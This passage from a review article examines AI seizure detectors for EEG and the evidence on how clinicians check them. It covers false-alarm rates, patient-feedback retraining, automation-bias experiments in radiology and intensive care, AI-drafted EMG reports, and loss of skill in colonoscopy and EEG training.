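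The review therefore recommends using the thresholds to decide who should look at the EEG next, not to justify giving a drug. If the burden is below 10%, doctors can prioritise other diagnoses, but they should repeat or extend the EEG if they still suspect seizures. A burden between 10% and 90% calls for an urgent opinion from a neurologist and continuous EEG. Above 90%, the team should tell the neurologist immediately and prepare to escalate treatment. *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus* likewise reports that current algorithms do well at the two extremes but less well in between, and can mistake periodic discharges or artefacts for seizures. The raw trace is most useful in this middle range, where the bedside team is least likely to be able to read it.

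Low readings also need some checking. In Villamar's study of routine care, Clarity missed seizures after cardiac arrest. Only selected patients in the study also had a full conventional EEG.

Point-of-care EEG seems to change treatment. In four prospective studies with 298 patients in total, it lowered the share of patients who received unnecessary antiseizure drugs by 26 percentage points (interval 2 to 50), though the studies differed a great deal from one another. These drugs can depress breathing or lead to intubation. The reduction can't be credited to the algorithm specifically, because a doctor who sees a normal trace may withhold a drug without help from software. In a separate study of 164 intensive-care patients, neurology residents first judged from clinical signs who was having seizures and then looked at the headband's EEG. Their sensitivity rose from 78% to 100%.

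The ANSeR trial avoided this problem by monitoring every infant with EEG and using the algorithm for only half of them. A similar trial in emergency departments would fit every patient with the headband and switch on the alerts for half of them. It could also record when someone first opened the trace, which would show whether alerts speed up expert review or replace it.

Another arrangement sends alerts to professional EEG readers. In Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care*, a physician describes plans to equip part of the hospital group's central monitoring unit with live AI analysis from early 2027. The analysis would cover EEGs from intensive-care units at all of the group's locations, and a model for its epilepsy monitoring units would follow. Staff in the central unit could immediately compare alerts with the waveforms if the number of alerts stays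 manageable.

### False alarms over weeks at home

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for two hours in an emergency department can become a burden for someone who wears a device for a month. Epitel's four sensors record for up to 30 days, according to Dina. Epileptologists who read four-sensor EEG without software found only 61% of seizures but made almost no false marks. The review *Noninvasive mobile EEG as a tool for seizure monitoring and management* reports that an algorithm working alone on such recordings found 90%, with 0.087 false alarms an hour. Over 30 days, the algorithm would raise about 63 false alarms, and the epileptologists would make one or two false marks.

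If the software lists possible seizures and a specialist reviews them, the specialist could remove false alarms but might also reject real seizures, since specialists who are strict when they search may also be strict when they confirm. If the algorithm's list included every seizure the epileptologists found, and they judged the list by the same standard, they would reject about a third of its correct detections.

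The work created by a false-alarm rate also depends on how often the patient has seizures. The same review describes a single-channel detector for absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness that can happen many times a day. It raised 0.23 false alarms an hour, or 5.5 a day, but 87% of its detections were correct. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, the protocol for a trial of a recorder implanted under the scalp, gives the same daily rate for its detector, which found 89% of seizures in nine people. At those rates, a patient with two seizures a week would have about 38 false detections and fewer than two correct ones each week, so about one detection in 23 would be correct.

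| Detector | Seizures detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| ANSeR, threshold 0.5 | 53% | 1.0 |
| ANSeR, threshold 0.3 | 75% | 8.6 |
| Four scalp sensors, algorithm alone | 90% | 2.1 |
| One-channel EEG, absence seizures | 98% | 5.5 |
| EEG under the scalp | 89% | 5.5 |
| EpiWatch, convulsive seizures | 98% | 0.08 |

The REAL-ASE team plans to have experienced technicians remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician sees the results. Clinicians will then receive annotated EEG and a summary once a week, and they can open the full recording at any time. This uses specialists' time sensibly, and a weekly review suits counting seizures and adjusting treatment. But if the software misses a seizure, or a technician mistakes one for an artefact, that hour will look seizure-free in the summary.

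EpiWatch, the last detector in the table, is a smartwatch app that provides no EEG for a reviewer to check. Brain & Life's *Smartwatch App Detects Seizures* reports a study of 242 people in hospital in which the app detected 46 of 47 tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizures and raised 56 false alarms in more than 16,000 hours, or about one every 12 days for each wearer. It missed one seizure because a caregiver was holding the person's arm. A parent can check an alarm by looking at the child, without any EEG training. The American Epilepsy Society (2026) also finds that noninvasive devices perform best on convulsive seizures. Bystanders can thus confirm the seizures that devices already detect well, but EEG readers must check the rest, which is harder.

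### Asking the patient

In a University of Pennsylvania study, patients did part of the checking. Goldblum, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, connected the EEGs of 13 hospital patients to a phone app. Despite the title, 11 of the patients had scalp electrodes and only two had electrodes inside the skull. They took part for a median of about five days. When the software detected a likely seizure, the app asked the patient to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". An earlier demonstration with seven patients, *Agentic AI Makes Real-Time Neural Data Conversational for Epilepsy Patients*, reported a delay of under three minutes from the EEG to the app.

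For scalp recordings, the team used SPaRCNet, the network whose core ProtoPMed-EEG reuses. They used its score for lateralised periodic discharges rather than its seizure score, because the former caught more seizures in practice. Before any retraining, the detectors in the study had a median sensitivity of 83% and raised 0.58 false alarms an hour, or about 14 a day. The app therefore sent questions only about the detections with the highest probability or, for electrodes inside the skull, the longest duration. It sent no alerts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m.

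The app sent 58 seizure alerts. Patients confirmed nine, rejected 22, were unsure about ten and left 17 unanswered. They answered 26 within ten minutes. Experts later classed the uncertain events as non-seizures.

A patient can supply information that the trace lacks. Someone who was brushing their teeth when the alert came can explain a rhythmic artefact that might puzzle a neurologist. Someone who felt a familiar warning sensation can report a seizure that scalp electrodes did not pick up. The patient also knows about a missed tablet or a bad night. When patients are asked whether they had a seizure, a "no" is much less informative, since it may mean only that they noticed nothing. Many seizures impair awareness or memory, some happen during sleep, and some cause no symptoms, so asking what the patient was doing might be more useful than asking whether it was a seizure.

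The study's figures show how much patients can miss. Among the six patients whose answers the team could use for retraining, the median share of clinician-marked seizures confirmed through the app was zero. The corresponding precision was 100%, presumably because patients who confirmed nothing were given a perfect score. Patients did far better with the hospital's ordinary alarm button, which they pressed for a median of 100% of seizures, although about half of their presses did not correspond to one. The comparison is not quite fair to the app, because patients could confirm only the events for which it prompted them. The app also sent 33 alerts about bursts of discharges between seizures. Patients answered about a quarter of these and confirmed none, as expected, since people rarely feel such activity.

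For safety, Goldblum and colleagues kept the original detector running throughout the patients' stay. They tested versions retrained on patients' feedback afterwards, by replaying the recordings, so no patient received fewer alarms. In the replay, retraining every three hours on button presses cut false alarms by a median of 78%. Retraining on answers from the app cut them by 73%, but with only six patients that reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), an October announcement from the National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, reports that feedback reduced false alarms by about 80% and gives the impression that this happened during the patients' stay. Starting from 14 false alarms a day, an 80% cut would leave about three.

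Sensitivity did not improve, and there is some reason to worry that the retraining method could lower it. The software treated EEG outside a confirmed seizure as seizure-free, except for detections that the patient had not answered or was unsure about. If a patient has a seizure, forgets it and answers "no", the detector learns to treat that pattern as a false alarm. If the detector misses a seizure during sleep, the software also uses that stretch as an example of normal EEG. Sensitivity held up over a few days in hospital, with settings that allowed only small changes to the model. Over months at home, the same process could gradually make a detector miss the seizures that the patient cannot notice.

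Goldblum and colleagues designed a safeguard in which a clinician labels the ten 90-second segments that the model classified with the least certainty each day. That is 15 minutes of EEG, about 1% of the recording. In a replay that used labels from EEG technicians, false alarms fell by 87%. But these segments will not include a seizure that the model confidently classifies as normal activity. Adding a few segments chosen at random, or from the hours when the patient was asleep, would give the clinician some chance of finding such a seizure.

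Patients could also ask the app questions, and it used a language model to search their results. According to the announcement, it answered more than 92% of questions about brain activity accurately. This figure means that the software correctly retrieved and analysed the stored data for 35 of 38 requests, but those data include the detector's mistakes. One example question in the earlier demonstration was whether the patient had had any seizures while asleep. The app can accurately report that the detector found none, but a patient who was asleep cannot tell whether the detector was right.

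## Experiments in other branches of medicine: explanations, errors and lost skill

A clinician's check matters most when the software is wrong, but EEG studies, including the ProtoPMed-EEG experiment, rarely show how clinicians respond to its errors. In radiology and intensive care, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and counted how often the doctors followed it.

### False marks on brain scans

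In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists with software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). Ten of the 20 scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop in an artery or a normal widening where a branch begins. The other ten had only correct marks. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, and did not know what the study was testing. The researchers first showed them five correct marks to build their trust in the software, and told them to look at the marks before the unmarked images.

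| Readers (three in each group) | False marks: artery rated "certainly" normal, without AI → with AI | False marks: follow-up MRI recommended, without AI → with AI | Real aneurysms found, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% |

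The software both helped and harmed the residents' readings the most. With it, they found every aneurysm, but they also recommended 12 more follow-up scans for arteries without aneurysms. The neuroradiologists hardly changed their ratings. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting resident could account for much of the difference. The link with experience therefore needs support from other studies.

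Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The patient would then get the same unnecessary scan that automation bias can cause, but the cause would be different because the doctor didn't believe the mark. A doctor who privately rejects an alert for status epilepticus might similarly give the drug.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing grades that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced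 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The difference between the two tasks may explain why the experts performed so differently. A neuroradiologist can recognise a marked loop as a loop, whereas neighbouring grades on a scale have no sharp boundary, so a suggestion can easily change which one a reader chooses. In EEG reading, rejecting a ventilator artefact is like rejecting the loop, but deciding whether discharges at about 2.5 Hz are a seizure is more like choosing a grade. A wrong label from the software would probably sway even experts in that decision.

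Sánchez objects that the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong far more often (12 in 40) than those of systems in clinical use. This objection is weaker for EEG, because most of Clarity's alerts for status epilepticus were false in the study by Alsherbini and colleagues. But a neurologist who sees that many false alerts may well become sceptical of all of them, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The size of the effect in mammography is therefore a poor guide to its size in EEG.

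### Cancers the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers handled false marks well.

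Experienced readers in both Munich and Britain resisted false marks, but the British readers searched less carefully when no mark appeared. The study is small, and the team deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the 32-point drop is not an estimate of the drop in routine screening.

The effect probably runs in the same direction in EEG, and the consequences could be worse. A radiologist who searches less carefully still has the whole mammogram on the screen, but a neurologist with 24 hours of EEG may open only the flagged stretches, or scroll quickly through the rest because the software found nothing there. The radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study described the same attitude. Many assumed that the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and worried little about missed aneurysms.

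### Explanations alongside wrong advice

The largest of these experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure, using the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the prediction came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

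| Advice | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were on their own. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

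Other results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when a map showed which areas had influenced the prediction, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports a much larger benefit from explanations. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with AI advice that deliberately conflicted with the case. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of those conflicting cases without explanations and in about 17% with them.

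Six readers at one centre are too few to overturn Jabbour's result, and the two findings may be compatible. A breast radiologist can judge whether a highlighted area contains a tumour, but Jabbour's participants were mostly generalists, who may not have known how to interpret a highlighted patch of bone. If that explains the difference, a highlighted stretch of EEG could help a neurologist reject a false seizure alarm but would be of little help to an emergency doctor who cannot read the trace. It would not help either of them with a seizure prediction.

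### Whether doctors use the explanations

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation listing the patient data that had influenced it most. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and by almost the same amount, 85 ml an hour, with the explanation. Since sepsis has no agreed correct dose, the experiment cannot show whether either shift was an improvement.

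The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how closely they followed the AI. This weakens any study that only asks clinicians whether they like an explanation, including the interviews about seizure prediction. Some doctors also complained that the listed variables made no physiological sense. An EEG reader could easily react the same way to a list of frequency bands.

The same group then ran a more realistic test, described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to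 carry it out. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, all invented by the researchers.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, and doctors had asked for one in 40% of all cases before they saw any advice.

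This is the most encouraging result for human oversight in these experiments, though the task was fairly easy. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. The doctors also had no time pressure and had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. In Kim's experiment, the readers saw the software's marks first. A seizure alarm also usually comes before the neurologist has looked at the EEG and formed an opinion to compare it with.

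*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 doctors whose eye movements the team could record. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations against 704 when it was safe. Average fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, which was not statistically significant. The team acknowledges that it had too few doctors to detect a difference, so this is weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when they need them.

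The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors were not trying to find out why the advice was unsafe. But the doctors had just examined the patient and may have recognised an extreme dose without a second look. A neurologist called about an alarm at night has not yet seen the recording, so they need to open the raw trace to check the alarm and would be guessing if they rejected it without doing so.

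### Advice that is hard to check

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the user can easily check its output. In screening mammography and colonoscopy, software marks a spot for the doctor to examine, and large trials have found that doctors detect more cancers or precancerous growths with it. By contrast, in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians may not have been able to tell when to trust the model.

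Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, offers some support, reporting that users defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. General instruction about AI does not seem enough to prevent this deference. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a chatbot about six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did so, and those whose chatbot's advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

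If Sánchez is right, the kind of EEG output matters more than how advanced the software is. A neurologist can check a flagged seizure with clear evolution in seconds. Checking a written interpretation of a whole recording takes much longer, because the neurologist must compare each statement with a different part of the trace. A seizure prediction is the hardest to check, since the trace contains no seizure to confirm.

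### AI-drafted reports of nerve and muscle tests

The trial closest to EEG reporting comes from a neurology clinic in Haifa, Israel. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, studied electrodiagnostic tests, which measure how well nerves conduct signals and record the electrical activity of muscles. They randomly assigned 200 patients to a physician's ordinary report or to one that a language-model system drafted and a physician revised. The same three physicians worked in both groups. Three other specialists, who did not know which reports involved AI, scored the findings and diagnoses from 0 to 1.

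The AI's drafts averaged 0.70, while the revised reports and the physicians' own reports both averaged 0.94. The drafts misclassified five of 75 abnormal tests as normal and two of 25 normal tests as abnormal. Physicians therefore corrected most of the weaknesses in the drafts, which is direct evidence that expert review can work in clinical neurophysiology. Like Festor's doctors, they also had their own findings to compare with the draft.

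But the AI had no measurable benefit for the patients. A score of 0.94 leaves little room for improvement, so the main benefit would have to be saved time, and the three physicians rated the reduction in workload at 1.7 out of 5. Gorenshtein and colleagues still suggest that the system may reduce workload for simple tests, which their own survey does not support. The drafts also had some effect on the final reports, which were longer than the physicians' own (93 words against 77) and contained more recommendations (0.5 per report against 0.09).

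EEG reports would probably be harder to correct. The system in Haifa worked from tables and figures, so a physician can check a statement about slow conduction against a number in a table. To check a statement that an EEG shows no seizures, a physician has to read the whole recording. The Haifa model was of the GPT-4o generation, and a newer one would presumably write better drafts. Physicians would then have less to correct, but the remaining errors might be harder to notice.

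### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping the skill to read EEGs without help. The main evidence that they might lose it comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors began using software that points out possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

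The 6-point drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study design cannot establish its cause. The study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, and the patients or the season may have differed. Three months is also too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change in habits.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, the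 less experienced doctors showed neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss.

This result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using the software in some procedures when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

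The Polish situation is closer to what a neurologist would face. A hospital that buys a seizure detector for intensive care will keep using it, and the same neurologist will go on reading other EEGs unaided. A decline in attention during those readings would matter even if it were reversible. No comparable study exists for EEG. The tasks also differ, because an endoscopist has to notice a growth as it passes across the screen, whereas a neurologist can stop, go back and measure a rhythm. Software may therefore weaken habits of searching more than the ability to interpret a pattern once someone has pointed it out.

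### Training the next EEG readers

Trainees have no established skill to lose, but they may never acquire it. In *The future of EEG education in the era of artificial intelligence*, McLaren, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ask whether neurologists should still learn to read EEG. They concede that current teaching is poor. Trainees see too few EEGs, programmes differ widely and few have objective standards, so many neurologists finish training without confidence in their reading. General neurologists with no further training interpret a large share of EEGs in the United States and Europe.

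McLaren and colleagues argue for teaching these readers better, including about the limits of AI, rather than replacing them with software, because a supervisor has to be able to disagree with it. They note that in cardiology, inexperienced readers may lack the confidence to override the computer's interpretation of an ECG. They also cite a comparison of three automatic detectors of epileptic discharges with a method in which experts supervised the software. The automatic detectors raised too many false alarms for clinical use, while the supervised method raised far fewer, kept good sensitivity and took less time than conventional reading.

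That comparison supports training people to judge what the software has flagged. It gives less support to their proposal that trainees spend less time scrolling through days-long recordings and more on excerpts the AI has marked as concerning. Trainees would see more abnormal patterns per hour, which could improve their ability to classify them. But they would get little practice in finding unmarked seizures, and they would see less of the normal variation and harmless artefact that a reader must know before calling anything abnormal.
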